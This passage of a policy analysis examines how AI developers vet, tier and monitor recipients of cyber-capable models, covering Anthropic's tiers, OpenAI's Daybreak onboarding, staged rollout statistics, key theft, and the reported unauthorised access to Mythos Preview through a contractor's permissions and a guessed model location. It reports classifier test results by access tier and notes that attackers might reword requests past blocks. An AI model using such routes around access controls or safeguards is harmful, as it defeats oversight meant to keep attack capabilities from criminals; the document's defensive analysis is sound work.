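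Anthropic's own test of the tiers suggests that a vetting mistake would do the most harm if it gave the wrong applicant Red Team Access. The company ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of ten multi-stage cyber operations. Help Net Security reports that the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt when the user had no special access. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

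A criminal who gets Defense Access by fraud therefore still faces the classifiers, and would have succeeded in 8% of these attempts. With Red Team Access the figure rises to 68%, and only vetting and later monitoring could stop the criminal. These are the company's own figures from ten challenges, and a determined attacker might get past the Defense blocks more often by rewording requests. But the gap is wide enough to justify spending most of the reviewers' time on Red Team applications.

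OpenAI limits the damage from a mistaken approval by keeping standard safeguards on its more capable Astra models unless the user has Red. Blue users get reduced refusals on some general models. Anthropic, by contrast, gives even an individual with Defense Access its most capable cyber models and relies on classifiers to stop attacks. If those classifiers have a gap, a dishonest Defense user can exploit it with a stronger model.

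### The people behind an approved organisation

Both companies mostly approve organisations and let them choose the users. Anthropic checks the identity of the person who applies, and an administrator can then add colleagues without a new application. For the two higher tiers, those colleagues must belong to the team named in the application. OpenAI may review a business as a whole instead of checking each employee.

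In the illustrative example, this could mean that the developer checks 200 of the 10,000 users, one for each recipient organisation, and employers vouch for the other 9,800. If one user in a thousand (an invented rate) is willing to misuse the model, the 200 organisations contain about ten such people, however well the developer has vetted the organisations. Employers' background checks may remove a few of them. Limits on numbers also help. An organisation with 50 users could have no more than 25 of them in Specialized Access.

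Security firms also pose a problem because they want to use the model for clients the developer has not vetted. OpenAI forbids recipients from reselling Daybreak or passing it on, and sends firms that want to serve customers to a separate partner programme. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service. In a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives only a finished report or repaired code. A firm with Defense Access can also apply to offer a product in which customers can't instruct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts, because those customers would gain much of the access that vetting is meant to restrict.

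### Ownership and foreign control

An honest, well-run company can still be unable to refuse an order from its owner or its government. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that Chinese law can compel firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operate. Anthropic had found that companies from countries where it doesn't sell, including China, were accessing its models through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. It was also concerned that these companies might use its models' outputs to train competing models.

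Since September 2025, Anthropic has therefore barred any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of such a country. This includes those more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there.

The reviewer has to follow the ownership chain upwards. Suppose a Chinese company owns 70% of a Dutch holding company, which owns 60% of an applicant in Singapore. Multiplying the two gives an indirect stake of 42%, so a reviewer who checks only the 50% limit would let the applicant through. But the Chinese company controls the Dutch one, which controls the applicant, so the wider rule about control should still exclude the applicant.

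An applicant with a 40% foreign owner is harder to judge. A US bank would have to identify any individual who holds a stake that large, but Anthropic's majority test does not automatically exclude the applicant. The developer has to find out whether the 40% owner appoints directors or can block decisions, and company registers often don't show this.

The rule also excludes companies that have done nothing wrong. A German maker of hospital software with a Chinese majority owner would be excluded, even though it may have thousands of patients' records to protect. Anthropic accepts this because it judges companies by what somebody could force them to do. That reasoning is defensible for a model that can break into power grids, but weaker for routine defensive help, which public models already provide.

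Ownership is only one sign that an applicant's access might pass to someone else. An early October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company also considers the legal environment where an applicant operates and the risk that someone could divert the model or compel access to it. The company is also more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, so even a firm owned entirely by Americans could fail on that ground.

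### Recipients chosen with the government

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave the US government a role in choosing who receives some AI models. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) says the order gave agencies 60 days to decide how capable at cyber work a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and to design a voluntary framework for cooperation with developers. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* says the framework lets a developer give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to "other trusted partners". The developer may also work with the government to select those partners. Mondaq quotes a clause stating that this part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

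If a developer waited until the 30 days were over before vetting anyone else, it would lose a quarter of a four-month head start. It could avoid most of this loss by vetting applicants while the government tests the model.

The government's role was voluntary for only ten days, until the Commerce Department's directive of 12 June, after which Anthropic needed clearance to bring back its two most advanced models. On 26 June, Anthropic announced that the government had cleared Mythos 5 for a "set of US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure" (MLex, *Anthropic cleared to redeploy Mythos 5 to certain US organizations*, 2026). Fable 5, which has more safeguards, stayed switched off. The government cleared the more dangerous model first because only organisations it had approved would receive it. Fortune (2026) took the continued block on Fable 5 as a sign that officials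 were wary of putting the technology on general sale, even with Anthropic's added limits.

The government also approved organisations rather than individuals. According to The Decoder, employees of approved organisations could use Mythos 5 even if they were not US nationals. The Decoder wrote that the clearance probably followed the one for OpenAI, which could offer its GPT-5.6 Sol only to selected customers at the time.

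It makes sense to involve a government, which may know that a foreign intelligence service has already broken into an applicant's systems. No registration document will show that. A government also has a better idea than an AI company of which water utilities and telephone networks a country most needs to keep running. The order gives the security of critical infrastructure as the reason for choosing early recipients.

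The objection is that officials could use this power to reward friends. The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* says the order effectively gives the administration a say in who joins schemes like Glasswing. Several of the policy analysts it consulted had concerns, but all agreed that some rule was better than none. One, from the libertarian Cato Institute, called the order an imperfect step in the right direction. The worry about favouritism is realistic because the same administration had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk that year after a dispute over contract terms.

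Unclear criteria make favouritism harder to detect. A hospital rejected under criteria such as "trusted partners" or "operate and defend critical infrastructure" cannot tell what it would have to change, or whether officials doubted its security, disliked its management or had never heard of it. Even the test used to decide which models the framework covers is classified, according to the House Republican Policy Committee, though officials may share results with developers. Foreign defenders had a further reason to complain, because Anthropic's June expansion of Glasswing had offered access in more than fifteen countries and the first clearance covered only US organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the government to widen access.

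There is still a conflict of interest when developers choose who gets access. Axios describes selective access as a new centre of power in cybersecurity, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. A developer has an obvious reason to favour large customers and may be less willing to approve a security firm that competes with its own products. Whoever chooses should publish the criteria, give each rejected applicant at least a general reason, and let someone who was not involved in the decision hear complaints.

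The US government now helps Anthropic review every new applicant for Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members move into that tier without another review for the models they already use. This avoids interrupting their work, but some organisations admitted hurriedly in April have the fewest restrictions without passing the review that new applicants face. A developer could let them keep working and review them over the following months.

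### How strict the check should be

Any check will mistakenly admit some unsuitable applicants and refuse some suitable ones. Suppose 10 of the 250 applicants in the illustrative example are unsuitable. A few are fronts for criminals, and the rest are too careless to be safe. The developer's check stops 8 of these 10 but also refuses 42 of the 240 suitable applicants. The 200 recipients in the example are therefore 198 suitable applicants and 2 unsuitable ones.

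Only 1% of the recipients are unsuitable, but 42 of the 50 applicants that the developer refused (84%) deserved access. The check correctly classifies most suitable and most unsuitable applicants. Most refusals are still wrong because suitable applicants outnumber unsuitable ones by 24 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them leads to many wrong refusals.

The next table shows what happens if the developer changes the check. All the figures are invented.

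| Check | Unsuitable applicants admitted, of 10 | Suitable applicants refused, of 240 | Total admitted | Unsuitable share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 42 | 200 | 1.0% |
| Faster and laxer | 5 | 12 | 233 | 2.1% |
| Stricter | 1 | 84 | 157 | 0.6% |
| Rushed but no laxer | 4 | 60 | 184 | 2.2% |

With the faster, laxer check, the developer accepts a plausible description of the work and skips the test reports and client references. It admits 30 more suitable recipients and 3 more unsuitable ones. If each recipient has 50 users and each user makes 100 requests a day, unsuitable organisations send 25,000 requests a day instead of 10,000. Gaining ten defenders for each extra unsuitable recipient may be worthwhile for a tier like Defense Access, where classifiers still block most attacks. It looks unwise for Red Team Access, where a single criminal recipient could break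 into many companies.

Making the original check stricter has a bigger downside. The developer stops one more unsuitable applicant but turns away 42 more suitable ones, which then have to defend themselves with a weaker model.

The last row shows that rushing reviews has a different effect from relaxing the standards. If reviewers keep the same standards but have half the time, they will miss warning signs in some files and misread good evidence in others. The developer then admits fewer organisations overall than under the original check, but twice as many unsuitable ones. Hiring more reviewers is better. At a full day for each file, the developer would need 12 or 13 of them to keep up.

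Reviewing refusals a second time can also help. Suppose a different reviewer reconsiders the 50 refused applicants and admits 30 of the 42 suitable ones and 1 of the 8 unsuitable ones. The total admitted rises to 231, of whom 3 are unsuitable. This is almost as many recipients as under the laxer check, which admits 5 unsuitable ones, but it requires 50 more reviews.

The developer should keep the file on a refused applicant and, if the applicant reapplies, compare the new answers with the old ones and ask what has changed. Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days. If each review started afresh and an unsuitable applicant had a 20% chance of passing each time, it would have a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. In August, however, OpenAI allowed neither retries nor appeals after a failed verification. This prevented repeated attempts, but a suitable applicant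 who was wrongly rejected could not get the mistake corrected.

Providers have gentler options than refusing a doubtful applicant. While Anthropic reviews an application for a higher tier, it gives the applicant any lower tier they already qualify for. A hospital that can't meet the security requirements can hire an approved firm to run the model for it. NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, a Spanish version of the October announcement, lists regional hospitals and municipal utilities among the operators that Defense Access is for. A check that mostly passes large companies would therefore miss part of its purpose.

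### Finding out the real error rates

The programme pages of OpenAI and Anthropic give no figures for how many applicants they refuse or how often they are wrong. OpenAI has documented at least one mistake. In its August guidance, it admitted a technical fault in its verification process, apologised, and said it had removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It probably removed access because the fault had let people through without a proper check, though the guidance doesn't state this. The guidance also doesn't give the number of accounts, so outsiders can't calculate an error rate from it. Some affected users could apply again, under the current rules and with no promise of approval.

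A developer can measure its wrong refusals fairly easily. It can mix a random sample of refused applicants' files with files of applicants it admitted, and give them all to an experienced reviewer who doesn't know the first decisions. If the reviewer would admit half of the refused applicants, the first check is either too strict or too inconsistent.

Wrong admissions are harder to count, because unsuitable applicants try to hide that they are unsuitable. The number of recipients the developer later suspends is only a minimum. The developer can get a better estimate by paying testers to apply as invented companies, with believable websites and documents, and counting how many are admitted. This estimate is still rough. If reviewers stop 8 of 10 false applicants, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, and real criminals may prepare better than the testers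 did.

The developer can also audit the recipients it has already admitted by calling their clients, tracing their owners again and asking for proof of the security controls they declared. But a small audit can easily miss unsuitable recipients. If 2 out of 200 recipients are unsuitable, a thorough audit of 50 chosen at random will miss both 56% of the time. If 10 are unsuitable, it will still miss all of them about 5% of the time. A developer that can audit only 50 should start with those that have the most dangerous access, and should not take a clean result as proof that the other 150 are safe.

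## Deciding how many recipients to admit and how fast

A developer that has found 200 suitable recipients can admit 50 first, see what goes wrong, and add the rest over the following weeks. This limits the damage if its preparations are faulty, but it leaves the other 150 defenders without the model in the meantime.

### Two rollouts in 2026

Anthropic started Glasswing with about 50 organisations and waited eight weeks before adding more. OpenAI piloted its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, for about two months and then announced access for thousands of people.

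| Date in 2026 | Company | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI | Starts the Trusted Access pilot |
| 7 April | Anthropic | Starts Glasswing with about 50 organisations |
| 14 April | OpenAI | Opens Trusted Access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams |
| 2 June | Anthropic | Adds about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries |
| 6 October | Anthropic | Merges Glasswing into a programme with three tiers |
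| 5 November | OpenAI | Offers GPT-6 Cyber to a few customers it has already vetted |

These numbers overstate the difference between the two programmes, because most people in OpenAI's programme got general models that refused fewer security requests. Only a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to be more permissive, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The February pilot had also reserved more permissive models for invited teams (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* reports that in November OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to every Daybreak Red customer on the same day it gave GPT-6 Cyber to a few of them.

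The companies also count different things. Glasswing's members are organisations, and if each had 50 users, as in the illustrative example, the first 50 members would have 2,500 users. OpenAI's April figure was a plan, and in November the company still put participation only at "thousands" of security professionals, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

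### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

Anthropic reported that by 22 May most of Glasswing's first partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws, bringing the total to more than 10,000. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

Mozilla could fix Firefox because it employs the people who write it. Patching was much slower in the more than 1,000 open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself, many of which rely on volunteers. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as high or critical. Anthropic and six outside security firms checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they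 needed more time to design patches.

Anthropic pointed out that most of its reports were recent and that maintainers normally get 90 days. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures it would not explain. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the details of unpatched flaws secret, but it can publish counts of what happened to them without helping attackers.

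Anthropic now publishes a ledger of its open-source findings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined it when the project was almost five months old. The ledger listed 2,736 findings, of which maintainers had fixed 202, or 7%. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two counts. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity has a commercial interest because he works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, but his figures come from Anthropic's own records.

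The October total of 129,000 flaws needs similar care. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026), an Italian news report, says that the total comes from only 33 organisations and that just over 9,300 patches have been released so far. If each patch fixed one flaw, that is about 7% of all the flaws found by the partners and Anthropic. The organisations sorted their findings in different ways, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), so the percentage is rough. Anthropic expects the true number of flaws to be at least five times higher, but that estimate may be too high if the members who answered its survey were the most active.

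Two days after publishing these totals, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It launched a free, opt-in scanning service for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to operators of critical infrastructure.

A developer should give most of the early places to organisations that can repair the flaws they find, such as those that own the code they scan. If ten recipients all scan the same volunteer-run library, its maintainers may receive ten overlapping sets of reports and fix no more than before. Recipients that scan other people's software should therefore pool their reports, so that each maintainer hears about each flaw once.

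### A small group or a large one

Fewer recipients mean fewer logins to steal and fewer employees who might misuse the model. A small group can still protect many people if its members make widely used software. Anthropic estimated that for most of the recipients it recruited in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a small-town hospital that installs the update benefits without using the model.

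But the hospital also has its own software, old equipment and badly configured machines that Microsoft will never examine. Attackers look for targets like these because the large companies are harder to break into. HaystackID, a data-services company, writes in its newsletter that defenders outside Glasswing "inherit the threat model without the tool".

Some evidence suggests that a wider programme finds flaws that large technology companies miss. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers. MikroTik released fixes, and the team confirmed that they stopped attacks it had already observed. CERT Polska's researchers directed the work and tested the findings themselves, so the discoveries were only partly due to the models. Still, a programme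 limited to the largest software makers would not have included that team.

Small defenders often need support as well as access to a model. A water utility with one IT employee may not have time to read the model's findings or money for long agent runs. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for organisations that protect essential services. Without such help, admitting many more small organisations may mostly add poorly guarded accounts.

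Small programmes also let AI developers choose which security companies get a new model before their competitors. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, had Mythos Preview from 7 April. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* lists the cloud-security company Netskope among the organisations admitted in June. The first two companies had the model eight weeks earlier, which was enough time to improve a product or win a customer.

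OpenAI presented its wider programme as an answer to this. One of its researchers told reporters that "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI wants to use objective criteria and automate more of the decisions, which helps a small company that meets the published criteria but knows nobody at OpenAI. However, OpenAI still chooses who gets its most permissive models first. Some researchers also complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed.

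*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, is mainly concerned with accountability: who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what an excluded organisation can do about it. It also warns that countries left outside may turn to open-weight models, including Chinese ones. A larger programme reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because some countries will still have to wait longer than others for access.

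The best number of recipients depends on how much harm an incident would do. A developer should admit many organisations quickly to a hosted defensive tier, far fewer to a tier whose classifiers block less, and fewer still if recipients will hold encrypted copies of the model.

### Expanding in stages

Staged release is older than these programmes. In 2019 OpenAI published successively larger versions of its language model GPT-2 so that people could assess each one before the next came out. With selective access, the developer can instead keep the model the same and enlarge the group of recipients. It admits some, watches them for a fixed period, and admits more only if the results meet criteria it wrote down beforehand.

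Suppose the developer admits 50 recipients and none has an incident, such as a stolen login or an onward transfer. The true incident rate could be zero, or the recipients could have been lucky. If each has a probability p of an incident during the period, the chance that all 50 avoid one is (1 − p)^50, which falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%. Statisticians call 5.8% the 95% upper bound because any higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time.

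After n clean recipients, the bound p is about 3/n when p is small. This comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The bound is about 6% after 50 clean recipients and 1.5% after 200.

The figure covers only the period the developer watched. If the developer watched 50 recipients for eight weeks, then at a rate of 6% every eight weeks, about a third of them would have an incident within a year, assuming the risk stayed constant.

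The bound also helps set the size of the next stage. If the developer adds 150 recipients to the first 50, as Anthropic did, a 6% rate would produce nine incidents among the newcomers over a period of the same length. To keep that worst-case figure at one, the developer could add only a third as many recipients as it already has at each stage. Going from 50 to 200 would then take five enlargements, and with two weeks of observation before each, the last group would wait ten weeks, more than half of a four-month head start. Nine incidents may be a tolerable risk if they are stolen logins and the developer can close each account within an hour, but not if they are leaked copies of the model.

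The stopping rule should define what counts as an incident and what happens after one. For example, the developer could stop admissions after any confirmed incident until it knows the cause and has checked whether other recipients have the same weakness. One incident among 50 raises the upper bound from about 6% to 9%. The developer shouldn't reset the count to zero and wait for a run without incidents, because with enough attempts it will get one by luck. If it has fixed the cause, it can start a new count, but should keep the old one on record.

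The 3/n calculation assumes that recipients are similar, that their risks are independent and that the developer detects every incident. Admitting recipients too quickly makes each of these assumptions less likely to hold.

A developer in a hurry admits familiar companies first because they are easy to vet. Glasswing began with companies like Apple, Google and Microsoft, which have large security teams, and only later added more power, water and healthcare organisations. Eight weeks without an incident at Microsoft would be weak evidence that access will go as well at a water utility. Glasswing as a whole did not have a clean record anyway, because outsiders reached Mythos Preview through a supplier.

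Recipients who share a supplier can all fail together. If 50 recipients rely on ten contractors and the main danger is a break-in at a contractor, the developer has observed only ten independent cases. The upper bound on the break-in rate is then 26% of contractors. Developers make this worse when they save time by bringing in many organisations through one reseller or login service.

If the developer detects only half of all incidents, 50 recipients with no detected incident give an upper bound of about 12% instead of 6%. Detection also takes time, so a login stolen yesterday will probably not appear in today's count. A developer who enlarges the group after two weeks may do so before detecting the first incidents.

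### What must be true before each enlargement

A clean record is not enough if the developer can't handle the larger group. Before going from 50 recipients to 200, it should be able to confirm the following:

- Reviewers have checked the new applicants to the usual standard. At ten files a day, 150 take three weeks. The developer should admit organisations as their files are ready, because announcing one date for all 150 puts pressure on reviewers to finish by then.
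- Staff can handle the alerts from the larger group on time, and are not already behind with those from the first 50.
- The register is complete. The developer can take 20 active keys at random from its server logs and look for the organisation and responsible person behind each. One missing entry is reason enough to wait.
- The developer has practised withdrawing access from a recipient and knows how long it takes.

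Alerts are the easiest of these to underestimate. In the illustrative example, 50 recipients send 250,000 requests a day. If classifiers flag one request in 10,000 and each alert takes half an hour to review, two analysts can handle the 25 daily alerts. With 200 recipients, there are 100 alerts a day, which require seven analysts. If the developer still has two, they can review only 32 a day, leaving 68 unread, and might detect only a third of incidents. If they then detected no incidents among the 200 recipients, the upper bound on the incident rate would be nearly 5%, not 1.5%.

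The developer should also look at how many of the flaws found by the first group have fixes. If the backlog of unfixed flaws is growing, new recipients who own their code can still help, but those who mainly scan other people's code should wait.

When one of these conditions is not met, the developer can pause new admissions and keep serving existing recipients while it catches up. It should allow a narrow exception for emergencies. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in a widely used program, as they were with PHP in October, the people repairing it need access that day. The developer can give a few named maintainers accounts that expire after a week, and finish the ordinary review while the maintainers work.

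## Issuing access and keeping a register of who holds it

An approved organisation can't use the model until somebody sets up its access. Suppose one of the 200 recipients in the illustrative example is a hospital with 50 users. The quickest way to connect it would be to email its IT manager a single key that never expires, but the developer then couldn't tell which of the 5,000 requests it received each day came from the hospital's security team and which came from a former contractor who had kept the email.

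### Setting up one organisation

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a more careful procedure. Once the hospital has passed review, OpenAI tells it which models it may use and where. Staff who log in use a workspace, the hospital's shared area in ChatGPT and in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Programs use a project, a section of the hospital's account with its own keys and settings. Approval alone changes nothing in either place, because reduced refusals start switched off. The hospital turns them on as follows:

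1. The workspace owner leaves Daybreak off in the settings that apply to all staff. The owner then switches it on for one role, such as "security team", and gives that role to chosen people.
2. An owner of the hospital's whole API account switches Daybreak on for one project that handles only internal security work. A person who owns just that project can't do this, and OpenAI doesn't allow it at all in an account's default project.
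3. The hospital creates a key inside the project. A key from another project doesn't carry Daybreak access.
4. Each user switches Daybreak on in Codex before making a request, and each program asks for it in the request itself.
5. The hospital sends a test request. It also names one person to run the first job and another to review the results.

More dangerous access comes with further conditions. An organisation with Daybreak Red must make its staff log in through its own login system (single sign-on). Programs that use GPT-6 Cyber must normally connect from approved network addresses.

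OpenAI recently made the fourth step stricter. With earlier models, a program that didn't specify a level of access got the highest level available to it. With GPT-6.1 Terra, it gets standard safeguards instead. If a programmer forgets the setting, the worst result is now an unnecessary refusal, which is easier to notice than excess access because somebody will complain about it.

With so many switches, people set some of them wrongly. A refusal may mean that the hospital used the wrong key, chose the wrong model or forgot a switch, and a corrected setting can take 10 to 15 minutes to take effect. If the developer is connecting 200 organisations in four weeks, it will need staff to answer questions about refusals, or impatient customers will look for ways around the controls.

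OpenAI's test request checks that an approved user can get in. A developer should also check that the same request fails when it comes from an employee outside the security team, uses a key from another project, or comes from an address that isn't on the list. These three tests take a few minutes per recipient and would catch a hospital that had switched Daybreak on for its whole staff.

Single sign-on matters most when people leave, because they lose access to the model when their employer closes their work account. Without it, someone at each recipient has to remember to tell the developer about every departure. If 15% of the 10,000 users change jobs each year (an invented rate), about 500 will do so during a four-month head start.

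### Keys that a thief can use

The developer's servers identify a program by its key, so anyone else who has the key looks like the same customer.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in a federal court in Virginia, and two months later it named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), by Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, reports that the group collected customers' login details from public sources and used them to get into accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Some members built tools for abusing the services, and others adapted the tools and sold them to people who made illicit images, including sexual images of celebrities.

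These are Microsoft's allegations as plaintiff, and it admitted in its complaint that it didn't know exactly how the group had obtained every key. But there is no dispute about the basic weakness, which was that people who had passed no checks were using the accounts of customers who had passed whatever checks Microsoft made.

A developer can make a stolen key less useful by having it expire quickly. If a hospital replaces its key every seven days, as Anthropic expects of organisations with Defense Access, a thief who finds the key at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average. With a key that lasts a year, the average is six months. If each of the 200 recipients has three keys, weekly replacement means 600 new keys a week, so software has to do it. For large recipients, it is better to have the hospital's server prove its identity each time and receive a pass that works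 for an hour. Employees then have no lasting key to paste into a public file by mistake. This does not help if the thief controls the server, because the server will keep fetching new passes.

A list of permitted addresses stops most people who steal a key and try it from their own computers, but not someone who has already broken into the hospital's network or an employee who relays an outsider's requests through that network.

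Spending limits also restrict what a thief can do with a stolen login. The hospital normally makes 5,000 requests a day, so if the developer sets one daily limit of 10,000 for the whole hospital, a thief can make another 5,000 without reaching it. With a daily limit of 200 for each user, a thief with one person's login gets only about 100 on top of that person's normal work. For agents, the limit should be on money or computing time rather than requests. The developer also needs somebody on call who can raise a limit within the hour, because a hospital under attack will suddenly use the model far more than usual and should not lose access to it then.

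### What the contract has to add

No setting prevents an approved user from doing work for an unapproved one, so besides banning resale, OpenAI forbids recipients from forwarding other people's requests through their accounts, building Daybreak into a product, or using it to provide security services to outsiders. A hospital with access can use Daybreak to examine its own systems, but it can't scan neighbouring clinics' systems as a service.

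This is a real loss for the clinics, which may have nobody else to ask. But if the hospital sent their requests through its own project, OpenAI would see only the hospital. It couldn't tell whether a request came from an actual clinic or whether that clinic had permission to test the system.

The contract also has to cover subcontractors. A hospital's "security team" may be mostly staff from an outside IT company, which may itself hire freelancers. The recipient should name every company whose staff will use the model and bind each one, in writing, to the rules it has accepted. US defence contracts already extend security rules to subcontractors in this way. A contractor that holds certain sensitive military information must report a cyber incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it and preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. It must also include the same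 clause in its contracts with subcontractors who handle that information.

For a model that can break into computers, 72 hours seems too long. A developer could ask for notice within 24 hours of the first suspicion, since a recipient that waits for proof may wait for weeks. The contract should list the events that must be reported, including a key left in a public file (even if nobody appears to have used it), a former employee whose login still works, and an agent that has touched a system outside its permission. Recipients will hide such events if reporting them means losing the model. The developer should therefore promise that an honest and prompt report won't by itself end a recipient's access, and reserve that penalty for recipients that fail to report.

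Audit rights let the developer check what the recipient has declared. The auditor needs the list of users, the login records, the contracts with subcontractors and an explanation of where the keys are. A hospital can therefore be audited without letting an AI company look through patients' records, which it would reasonably refuse to do. If the recipient doesn't trust the developer, an independent firm can do the audit. The developer should agree these terms with the recipient before issuing the first key, because afterwards the recipient has little reason to accept them.

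### The Mythos Preview incident

Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview suggests that a developer should treat its own suppliers the same way as its recipients. Two weeks after Anthropic announced the model, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and one anonymous source, who feared reprisal.

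Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reproduces a passage from the report. The group met in a private Discord channel where members hunted for information about unreleased models. One member had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models, which came with permission to use some of the company's models and software. The group then guessed where Mythos Preview was online, based on the format Anthropic had used for other models. A data breach at Mercor, a company that helps AI developers train their models, had revealed that format.

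The person told Bloomberg that the group wanted to play with new models and didn't want to cause damage. It had avoided cybersecurity work and tried tasks like building simple websites so Anthropic wouldn't notice. The group also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was looking into a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment, and told CBS News it had detected nothing beyond that environment (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). The table separates the claims by source.

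| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Anthropic was investigating reported access through a supplier's environment | Anthropic |
| Anthropic had found no effect on its own systems | Anthropic, in April |
| The group could use Mythos Preview | Bloomberg's source, with screenshots and a live demonstration |
| The group had used it since 7 April | Bloomberg's source and documents |
| A contractor's permission and a guess about the location made this possible | Bloomberg's source |
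| The group ran no cybersecurity requests | Bloomberg's source |
| The group could use other unreleased models | Bloomberg's source |

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* mentions the demonstration that Bloomberg saw. This is good evidence that the group had access at the time, but it doesn't show what the group had done earlier. Someone who had used the model to look for flaws would have good reason to say they had only built websites.

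Later accounts are less careful. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the contractor breached a protected environment and then let colleagues in, which goes beyond the Bloomberg passage. Underhill (2026), in *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, quotes an outside security executive who understood that the users had reportedly got in "by just changing a model name". Anthropic had not confirmed this.

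Tom's Hardware better explains how the information about Anthropic's format got out. The intruders had reached Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that somebody else had already compromised. So the group may have benefited from a break-in at a supplier of one of Anthropic's suppliers. A developer can't prevent every such leak, so it should assume that outsiders can work out where a new model is.

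Knowing the location should not have been enough to get access. Logging in establishes who a person is, but the server must still check whether that person may use the particular model. If the contractor's permission covered only older models, the server should have refused that account's requests for Mythos Preview. It is unclear from the reports whether the permission was too broad or the check was missing. If OpenAI's arrangement for its Cyber models works as described, it would help in either case, because GPT-6 Cyber needs its own approval.

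Comparing accounts would have worked much better than a classifier that looks for attacks, which would not have flagged people building websites. On 7 April only about 50 organisations were supposed to have the model, and Anthropic could have listed every account that used it that day and looked for any that didn't belong. If the supplier's account was authorised, Anthropic would also have needed to compare the individual users and their network addresses.

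Anthropic may have done some of this, but its statement referred to "a report claiming unauthorized access", which suggests that it learned of the problem from journalists. Two days after Bloomberg's report, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group reportedly still had access.

### How likely it is that somebody passes access on

Quiroz-Gutierrez also interviewed David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, who wasn't surprised. He thought thousands of people at the approved companies probably had the model, and that each additional person made a leak more likely.

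To put his reasoning into numbers, suppose each of the 10,000 users in the illustrative example has a 0.01% chance per year of passing access to somebody the developer didn't approve. The chance of at least one case in a year is then 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. The next table gives the result for other assumptions.

| Users | Yearly chance for each user | Expected cases in a year | Chance of at least one |
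|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.01% | 0.25 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 63% |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | 2.5 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 99.995% |

Nobody knows how often users share their access. One person in 10,000 per year seems low for something as ordinary as lending a colleague a login. At one in 1,000, at least one case a year among 10,000 users is nearly certain. To bring that chance below 10%, the developer would need a rate of about one in 95,000, which no background check can achieve.

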